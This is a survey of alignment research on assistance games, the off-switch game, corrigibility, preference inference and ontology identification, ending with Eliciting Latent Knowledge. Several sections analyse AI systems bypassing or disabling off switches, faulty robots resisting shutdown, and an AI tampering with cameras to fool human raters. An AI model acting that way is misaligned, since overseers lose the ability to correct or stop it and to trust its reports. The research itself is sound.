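### A game with one shared payoff

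*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot watch a human, infer the human's reward function and adopt it. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that adopted a human's morning reward function would want coffee for itself, when it should want the human to have coffee. The harder flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the human acts as if no robot were there. Someone making coffee efficiently won't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is, and a robot that only watches can't ask what a button does.

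Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot, with these parts:

- a set *S* of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, each standing for one thing the human might want;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*<sup>H</sup>, *a*<sup>R</sup>; θ), where *a*<sup>H</sup> and *a*<sup>R</sup> are the human's and the robot's actions;
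- a prior over the first state and θ, and a discount factor.

At the start of the game, the first state and θ are drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state and choose their actions. They then receive the same reward, and each sees the other's action.

Each θ corresponds to one candidate utility function, so the robot's belief about θ is a posterior over utility functions, as in Dewey's value learner. The model adds a human who takes the robot's learning into account. Because the human and the robot share a payoff, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, without the designers adding either as a goal.

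Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem of finding the best pair of policies to a problem for a single agent, using the fact that θ is the only private information in the game. When two cooperating players each have private information, the general problem is far harder than planning for one. The single agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a table with one action for every possible θ. The human looks up the true θ and takes the action listed there. The coordinator sees that action and updates its belief about θ.

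The coordinator therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent acting without seeing the whole state. Its hidden state combines the world state with θ, which gives |*S*|·|Θ| possibilities. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same expected reward. So the robot can play optimally while remembering only the current state and its belief about θ.

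The tables are still a problem because, with five human actions and ten possible goals, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, to consider at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the human has full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Their method also works with humans who are not perfectly rational. Researchers now study such games under the broader name of assistance games, and Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues present a method for solving them at scale in *AssistanceZero* (2025).

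Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the coordinator plans for both players even though nobody can program the human, a difficulty that faster computation doesn't remove. A robot that expects the human to follow the coordinator's optimal table may misinterpret the actions of someone who doesn't know it.

### Why an expert is not the best teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that a human who simply does the task well may teach badly. The human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot, which starts with a uniform prior over θ, watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

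An expert who ignores the robot makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below. A robot that expects this and sees two staples believes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Since it won't learn anything more before it acts, it can treat θ as 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it instead sees one paperclip and one staple, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

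If θ is really 0.49, the human does better by not acting like an expert:

| The human makes | Value of the human's items | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making two staples yields a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each yields 51, so the human should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554). The true expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. If the robot learns to expect the human's new behavior, its responses stay the same, so neither player has a reason to change.

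The example proves that expert demonstrations aren't always the best ones. To see whether this matters in a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulations on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the run, either maximizing reward or following a path chosen partly to be informative. The robot then inferred a reward function with a standard algorithm, started again from a random position and acted alone. In one illustrated case with two good areas, the reward-maximizing human went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The human who aimed to be informative visited both.

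They tested 500 random reward functions with 3 features of the grid and with 10. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost because it didn't know the true function. The other two measured how far the inferred function was from the true one. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three (every *F* statistic was above 962, with *p* < 0.0001). These statistics show that the difference was consistent but don't measure its size. The simulated teacher knew exactly which algorithm the robot was using, which few human teachers would know.

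A further test varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be, and regret was lowest in the middle of the range. A robot learns nothing from a demonstration if it expects random behavior, but if it expects perfection, many reward functions predict the same path and the human has no way to distinguish between them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives conditions under which a human who teaches and a robot that interprets the actions as teaching can reach an optimal solution of the full game with only one step of this reasoning.

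### The off-switch game

In November 2016, the same four researchers used a small game of this kind in *The Off-Switch Game* to study when a robot would let a human switch it off (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The robot has a plan whose utility to the human is *U*. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan at once, which bypasses the off switch. It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

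Suppose the robot believes that *U* is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Acting at once has an expected value of 10, the average of *U*. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the plan when *U* is positive and press the switch when it is negative. Positive values have a total probability of 0.6 and average 30, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The robot therefore waits, although it thinks the plan is probably good. If the human presses the switch, the robot learns that the plan would have done harm.

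The general theorem concerns the incentive to wait, Δ, which is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. With a rational human,

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\;\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}\;\ge\;0$$

In the example, the two terms are 18 and 0.4 × 20 = 8, so Δ is 8, the difference between 18 and 10. The robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly prefers to wait if it assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*. This restates Good's theorem on free information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether *U* is above or below zero.

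A year earlier, Soares and colleagues had studied agents with shutdown buttons that were at best indifferent to a press. This robot differs because it treats a press as evidence about *U*. If lightning triggered the switch half the time, regardless of *U*, waiting would be worth only 5 and the robot would bypass the switch.

### Human mistakes

A human who sometimes decides wrongly is partly like lightning. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever *U* is. A human who was always wrong would allow exactly the harmful plans, for an expected utility of −8. Waiting is therefore worth

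$$18(1-e)-8e=18-26e$$

which falls below 10 once *e* exceeds 8/26, or about 0.31. Beyond that, the robot does better to act without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The human allows the plan with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*U*/β</sup>), where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the human in the example errs about 14% of the time, but waiting is still worth about 16.5. If the human erred at that same rate for every value of *U*, waiting would be worth 14.4.

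For a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows the plan, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The other term is what it gains because the human's choice depends on *U*, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is nearly certain of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

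In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making the robot more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of plans available.

Asking must also burden the human very little. If considering the plan in the example reduced the human's utility by more than 8, the robot would go ahead without asking.

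### When the robot knows things that the human doesn't

The human in the original game knows *U* exactly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, because people most want an off switch for systems that may know far more than they do. Here the human and the AI each see part of the situation, and *U* depends on all of it.

In one example, the AI has code that will delete some of the human's files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, which only the human knows. The code is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, which only the AI knows. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

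| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from saying yes on version 1.0 and refuses. On version 2.0, the human expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The expected payoff overall is 1. The two do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well. So even when the human is perfectly rational and the AI has the same goal, they do best if the AI sometimes bypasses the switch.

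Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human's observations already contain everything relevant in its own. If the AI's observations contain everything relevant in the human's, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, simple remedies such as giving the human more information, giving the AI less, or letting them exchange a limited number of messages can make the AI defer less often. However, more information never lowers their expected payoff, so the AI that bypasses the switch in these games is serving the human. Designers therefore can't use the fact that an assistant always lets them switch it off as a sign that it has the right goal.

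### Deference ends when uncertainty does

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI have argued against the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, that uncertainty makes an AI accept correction only for a while. They call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color and is unsure only about the color.

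In the off-switch game, the robot has reason to let the human switch it off because the human knows something about its goal that it doesn't. But the robot may do better to keep running, study the human until it knows what the human knows, and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the human's decision being the robot's only source of information. With other sources, they note, the robot might disable the switch, learn about *U*, and decide for itself.

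The worked example shows how the incentive shrinks as the robot learns. In each row below, the robot still expects the plan to be worth 10, but its belief is narrower:

| Range of *U* the robot considers possible | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a rational human | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
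| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, the robot gains nothing by asking, and the slightest chance of human error makes it prefer to act.

One reply is that there is nothing wrong with this. If *U* really lies between 0 and 20, the plan is good for the human, a press would be a mistake, and a robot that ignores it does what the human wants. This seems right for a robot that learns correctly from adequate candidates, because it wouldn't be both confident and wrong. But many people want an off switch because they doubt that anyone will get the candidates and the learning rule right the first time. Uncertainty about the goal gives no protection against that kind of error once the robot has finished learning.

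### A mistake in the robot's own model

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out what happens when designers make an error in the robot's reward function. In his games, the human's parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A programming error flips a sign in 10% of robots, so they value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. These robots have the correct prior over θ and learn about it properly, but they take the risky action whatever they learn, because they always value it above the safe one.

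A flipped sign coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games. The human loses 50 in each of these games, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. The human can earn at most 2 in any other game, so playing loses money on average. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, since the faulty robot expects 54 from continuing.

Carey then tried several repairs:

- If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the situation where the command works, the faulty robot takes it.
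- If the designers add a large reward for shutting down, healthy robots shut down too, and nobody gains anything.
- If they compensate the robot for what it loses by shutting down, a simple form of Armstrong's indifference, the outcome depends on trifles. The faulty robot accepts shutdown if avoiding it has a tiny cost, but it avoids shutdown if it can earn a tiny profit that way, for instance by using the switch for spare parts.

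Carey chose the numbers, so the games show that such failures are possible, but not how likely they are. The mechanism is general, though, and he points out that a wrong prior causes the same failure as a wrong sign. In the off-switch game, a robot whose designers left every negative value of *U* out of its prior would treat each press of the switch as a human error, however many times the human pressed it.

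The theorem about waiting assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave misspecified models to future work. Carey argues that designers can't solve this problem by including every possibility in the prior, because reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems will therefore depend on approximations that may be wrong. He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. Any off switch depends on some part of the system working correctly, and one small part is easier to check than an entire prior. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described within the cooperative framework, but he doesn't do so.

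### Preferences and irrationality

All these models need an assumption about how the human's actions depend on the human's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer without one. They represent a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function and *p* is a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. To make the task easier, they assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every state and only has to split this behavior into a planner and a reward function.

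It can't, because every reward function fits with some planner. Three extreme explanations always work:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants, at every moment, to do exactly what he or she is doing, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants the reverse and is perfectly irrational, always picking the worst action by his or her own standards.

For any sensible explanation (*p*, *R*) of a person's behavior, there is an opposite one, (−*p*, −*R*), in which the person has the opposite goal and pursues it exactly backwards. More data can't help, since the learner already knows all of the person's behavior.

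Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations, as AIXI does by favoring shorter programs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here. Any pair that explains the behavior must contain enough information to reproduce it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior. The three extreme explanations need only a few more lines of code than the behavior does, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both signs also adds almost no code, so a sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

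The remaining step is a conjecture that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the extreme ones. The argument for it is that a sensible explanation has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of each such effect. All the results also depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and an artificial language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. Leike and Hutter found the same weakness in AIXI.

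People often agree when they judge each other's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behavior, which they didn't get from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small number of them would let a learner infer the rest. Learning values from behavior is therefore still possible under the theorem, but somebody has to supply some of these assumptions, because a better learning algorithm can't replace them.

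*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes particular human biases in a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. The main bias is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of an outcome *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* sets the strength of the effect. With *k* = 1 and steps of a day, someone will take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but will prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. By the thirtieth day, they will prefer the $100.

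The model of Evans and colleagues distinguishes people who foresee that they will give in to temptation from people who don't. Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in too, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store. A rational person who knew the area would take neither route, whichever place they preferred. In another test, the same person eats at the donut store twice and at the cafe once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe.

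The model also allows for false beliefs. Beth's detour may mean that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. A learner that uses this model could in principle handle Soares's operator, whose contentment depends on a false belief about the friend.

Evans and colleagues showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, then asked them to rate explanations of the two paths. People gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. This supports the model's description of how people interpret each other in a simple, familiar setting. But 0.59 is not far from even odds. The researchers also had to choose the possible biases in advance, and the learner would draw wrong conclusions if a bias were missing from the list, much as Dewey's agent does when a utility function is missing.

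Restricting the kind of decision can also help. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how to infer the way people weigh one type of mistake against another from repeated yes-or-no decisions they make without knowing all the facts. Imagine a doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of a disease is at least 20%. If the doctor is rational, they must consider missing a sick patient four times as bad as treating a healthy one. If every diagnosis were certain, the doctor's choices would fit any ratio. The paper proves that such preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that a learner can sometimes identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the setting assumes in advance that the person's preferences are a ratio between two known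 mistakes, and they say a learner needs assumptions of this kind.

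## Ontology identification

An ontology is the set of entities and states that a world model uses. Ontology identification is the problem of finding, in a new or learned world model, the things that a goal originally referred to. All the learners described so far avoid this problem because their candidate goals use terms that their world models already contain. For example, the robot in the office-supplies game has to learn how much paperclips are worth, but it can always identify them. An agent that improves its world model may lose this advantage.

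### Goals that outlive their terms

De Blanc (2011) gave the earliest formal treatment of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. For example, an agent that uses a classical model of physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature in this model depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's programmers write the goal as a function of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. The region still has a temperature, but the utility function takes atoms as its input and the new model doesn't supply any. The agent can't plan toward its goal until it resolves this mismatch, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

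AIXI avoids ontological crises because its rewards are part of its observations, and the possible observations stay the same whichever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejected this solution because an agent may manipulate its rewards. But a goal defined over the world depends on how the agent describes the world, so Hibbard's matching of specifications to learned models already required solving a version of the ontology identification problem.

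Soares described what an agent might do if its world model changed and nobody adapted its goal to the new model. In his example, programmers want the agent to produce diamonds. They label training outcomes by the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, inspect the agent's atomic world model, and write a tool that finds the carbon atoms in it. The agent later develops a nuclear model, whose basic entities are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon atoms there, so the agent is indifferent among all the outcomes in its best model.

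The agent keeps acting, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives the nuclear model a probability of 99.9% and some atomic model the remaining 0.1%. One plan would make a million diamonds, but only if the nuclear model is right. Another would make ten diamonds, but only if the atomic model is right. The tool counts no diamonds in the nuclear model, so the first plan has an expected utility of 0 and the second 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. The agent chooses the second plan, although it is almost certain that the plan will produce nothing its programmers want. It might devote all its resources to some far-fetched world, such as one in which a giant machine made of the atomic model's atoms generates observations that fit the nuclear model.

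A chemist would tell the agent that a nucleus with six protons is a carbon atom. Programmers could write that rule in advance only because physicists have already discovered nuclei. Programmers can't write the corresponding rule for a theory that nobody has thought of yet.

### De Blanc's map between models

De Blanc proposed automatically translating an agent's utility function from one ontology to another. The programmers write one ontology, *O*<sub>0</sub>, by hand and define a utility function *U* over its states. The agent later comes to prefer another ontology, *O*<sub>1</sub>. In practice, de Blanc expected programmers to define a family of ontologies and translate *U* into all of them before switching the agent on.

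The method applies to finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action *x*, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent makes an observation that depends on that state. Either step can involve chance. A model with *n* states and *s* possible observations consists of:

- an *n* × *n* transition matrix *T<sup>x</sup>* for each action, in which each column gives the probabilities of the next state from one present state;
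- an *s* × *n* output matrix *A*, in which each column gives the probabilities of the observations in one state.

Both ontologies use the same actions and observations. Translation requires a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If there are *n*<sub>0</sub> old states and *n*<sub>1</sub> new ones, φ is an *n*<sub>0</sub> × *n*<sub>1</sub> matrix. The new utility function is *U* composed with φ:

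$$U_1(j)=\sum_i U(i)\,\phi_{ij}$$

A new state *j* therefore gets the average utility of the old states it might correspond to.

De Blanc wanted φ to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. If the models are isomorphic, meaning they differ only in the names of their states, φ should match their states one to one and preserve their structure. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to doing this. The last condition is the useful one. De Blanc reasoned that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble that reality and therefore each other.

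To measure the resemblance, he added a map φ<sup>−1</sup> from old states to new ones, which need not be an exact inverse of φ. Each model should then be able to simulate the other. To predict the result of action *x* in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ<sup>−1</sup>. This should be close to the new model's own prediction. The translated states should also give nearly the same observations as the new ones, so *A*<sub>0</sub>φ should be close to *A*<sub>1</sub>.

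De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse guide to the first. Write *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) for the sum of the divergences between matching columns of two matrices. The method looks for the φ and φ<sup>−1</sup> that minimize

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

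The paper's formula has φ<sup>−1</sup>*A*<sub>0</sub>φ and φ*A*<sub>1</sub>φ<sup>−1</sup> in the two observation terms. The matrices' dimensions don't allow these products, so the version above follows de Blanc's written description instead.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere.

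The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allowed that it might, less plausibly, stop one cell short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

A simple hill-climbing program, which keeps making small changes that improve the score, started from random maps and reached several different local optima. The best of ten runs produced this φ, with one row for each new cell:

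| New cell | Old left end | Old second cell | Old third cell | Old right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle cell has no single counterpart, so the map divides it almost equally between the two old inner cells. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as intended.

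No map could make the two corridors match perfectly. Suppose the agent is in the second of the five cells and steps right. φ maps its starting cell to the second of the four old cells, and the old model moves the agent to the third. De Blanc's φ<sup>−1</sup> then puts the agent in the third new cell with a probability of only 0.283, and in the fourth with 0.715. In the new model the agent is certainly in the third, so this step adds −ln 0.283, or about 1.26, to the sum. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true of the two end cells but not of the middle cell, where a round trip returns to the same cell only 27.6% of the time.

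### What the corridor doesn't test

The corridor is an easy case because the agent can observe its goal directly. If φ matched the new right end to any old cell other than the old right end, it would predict the wrong observation there, and the divergence would be infinite. An agent that only wanted to *observe* the right end would have gone to the same place without any translation. De Blanc's example therefore doesn't include the kind of goal his method is meant for, which is one that observations alone don't determine.

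Such goals also show why structure alone is not enough to determine the map. Suppose the old model includes a coin in a sealed box that never affects anything the agent can see or do, and the agent wants the coin to lie heads up. Swapping heads and tails in φ and φ<sup>−1</sup> leaves every term of the sum unchanged, so the method can't distinguish the right translation from one that reverses the goal. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a consistent translation between "Latin" and "English" pairs the concepts of zero and one with their opposites. Choosing among consistent translations requires information from outside the structure.

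Another limitation is that each column of φ must sum to 1, so every new state must correspond to something in the old model. The map therefore cannot show that the object of a goal never existed.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said he wanted only to open the subject. He acknowledged that the method was computationally intractable for large ontologies. With a thousand old states and a million new ones, φ alone would have a billion entries. He also left open what to do when the agent's sensors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when the states are continuous.

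### Looking for atoms inside a program

A finite state model has a list of states to translate, but AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict observations, and a program can represent the world in any format. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) asks how to measure the amount of diamond in such a hypothesis. His measure is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, summed over time. Calculating it requires knowing which parts of the program represent atoms.

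Soares found it plausible that any detailed and accurate model of a world containing diamonds has some structure that roughly corresponds to atoms, much as the atomic model has something that corresponds to water. But he thought the correspondence might be convoluted and full of edge cases, and he described the concepts in which people state their goals as "flawed and leaky abstractions". Carbon-14, for example, is radioactive and has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, though both have six protons. A goal defined in an atomic model with only one kind of carbon doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Soares considered de Blanc's paper a preliminary examination and the problem still open.

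He also warned against assuming that today's physics is final. Reality looked Newtonian to scientists in earlier centuries, and an agent meant to surpass its programmers' knowledge must be able to adapt to similar surprises.

*The Value Learning Problem* instead suggests keeping the labelled training data and reinterpreting it whenever the world model changes. An agent might infer what the programmers were labelling with the same methods it uses to infer a model from its sense data. Suppose the programmers labelled some camera images as showing diamonds. The atomic model explains those images by lattices of carbon atoms, and the nuclear model explains them by lattices of six-proton nuclei. Because both models explain the same data, the agent could then apply the label to the lattices of nuclei without a direct map between the models.

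Soares thought this promising but far from ready to formalize. He suspected it would require a better understanding of multi-level world models, since people rarely think of everyday things as collections of atoms, and the higher levels seem to be the relevant ones for describing goals. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also treats ontological crises as part of the problem of multi-level models, and points out that the levels don't match perfectly and may seriously contradict one another.

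Re-binding is also difficult because the images have many causes, including the diamond, the light it reflects and the camera. A label could attach to any of them. If it attaches to whatever makes the camera show a diamond, the delusion box problem returns.

### One problem or several?

In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that "ontology identification" covers several problems that differ greatly in difficulty. Some changes make a model more or less detailed, as when subatomic theory replaces atomic theory. Others change the context but not the level of detail. A pointing finger, for instance, is harmless in some cultures and very insulting in others. A goal can also turn out to refer to something that doesn't exist, like an instruction to find the sister of someone who has none.

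The distinctions are useful because a solution to one case may do nothing for another. A rule that identifies carbon atoms with six-proton nuclei doesn't help a robot decide whether to point. De Blanc's method could at best handle changes of detail, and it would always match the missing sister to somebody.

Pärnpuu also explains why the problem had attracted so little work. Programmers could still avoid it by designing a system's representation themselves, or by stepping in whenever it changed. Neither method works when an agent revises its model on its own and in ways its programmers can't predict.

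Paul Christiano raised a different doubt in an online discussion. He agreed that any complete solution to value learning would have to deal with ontology identification, but he didn't think this made it a good problem to study separately. He thought the harder task was to infer what people want from what they do, given that they make mistakes. He couldn't see how anyone would solve that task without dealing with ontology identification, or how a solution to ontology identification would help with it. He also doubted that multi-level models would be enough. He argued that facts about his dog might follow from physical data and the laws of physics, but that people don't represent them as summaries of physical data.

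The defence was that simple versions would still be useful, for instance in a system that carries out concrete physical tasks, and that nobody had a promising direct approach to the harder problem. This seems a fair reply if the aim is to make diamonds, but it is weaker for learning human values, where a person's mistakes are hard to tell apart from their outdated ontology. Someone who makes a poor choice because they don't know about quantum physics could look to the learner like someone who wanted the poor result.

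### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problem returned in the 2020s in several forms, including concept extrapolation, an approach to ambiguous labels. Christiano, who had by then made ontology identification the focus of much of his research, gave the most detailed restatement. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to highly rated ones.

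Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or rig the camera, so that the predicted video still looks perfect. But the predictor can predict that video correctly only if its internal computation somehow reflects the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

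In "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", two ontologies exist side by side, one in the AI and one in the people who ask it questions. The desired reporter is the "direct translator", which maps between the ontologies as de Blanc's φ does. If the AI's model records what is at every position in space and a person thinks only of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, the translator can search the positions for the diamond and report which description fits.

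The reporter to avoid is the "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer. Trainers can supply reliable answers only for situations that people understand, and in those situations the simulator and the translator give the same answers. They therefore get the same training score, so the data provide no reason to favor the translator. If labelers make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake.

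Christiano and colleagues then looked for a penalty that would make training prefer the translator. They tested each idea by searching for a conceivable case in which it fails:

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favor the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| complexity | the translator needs links to the human model's concepts, while the simulator needs the entire human model | if the AI's model is large enough, the links are more complex than the human model |
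| long computation | the translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached | the training questions may be easy for a simulated human to answer |
| reading late stages of the prediction | the predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | a thief may rig the camera first, which settles what people will believe before the theft happens |
| working with many different predictors | a translation is specific to one predictor | the simulator can check which predictor it is reading and give nonsense answers for any other |

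"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing answers that are inconsistent across different situations, but a bad reporter could use its computation to make its answers look consistent. The paper presents limiting computation as the most promising approach, since a clever choice of training questions might make simulating a human require more computation than translating.

These counterexamples need only be possible, not likely. They show that none of the penalties is guaranteed to work, but not how often one would fail in practice. This standard suits the research group's stated aim of finding methods that work even in the worst case, but it makes the results hard to compare with experiments.

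In the report, Christiano and colleagues also worried more about messy mismatches between ontologies, in which a network's internal processing doesn't correspond to any concept a person would recognize. They considered a switch from one physical theory to another a helpful illustration but an unlikely source of trouble. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty, and they hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

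Researchers still use the framework. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the problem in terms of the same two reporters, then trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, with that quality given to the model as an input. At deployment, the developers set the input to describe an ideal evaluator. The training data don't include an ideal evaluator, so the method relies on the model extending the pattern toward the truth rather than merely toward a more attentive human judge.

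### Natural abstractions

Translation would be easier if different minds tended to form the same concepts. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones. Most of what happens in one part of the world has no noticeable effect far away, so a short summary of it is enough to predict distant events. The hypothesis holds that most human concepts are summaries of this kind.

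Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about when one agent's concept must also be present in another agent's model. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observable quantities, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's hidden variable is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once its value is known, *X*<sub>1</sub> gives no further information about *X*<sub>2</sub>.
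- Redundancy: *X*<sub>1</sub> alone is enough to determine its value, and so is *X*<sub>2</sub> alone.

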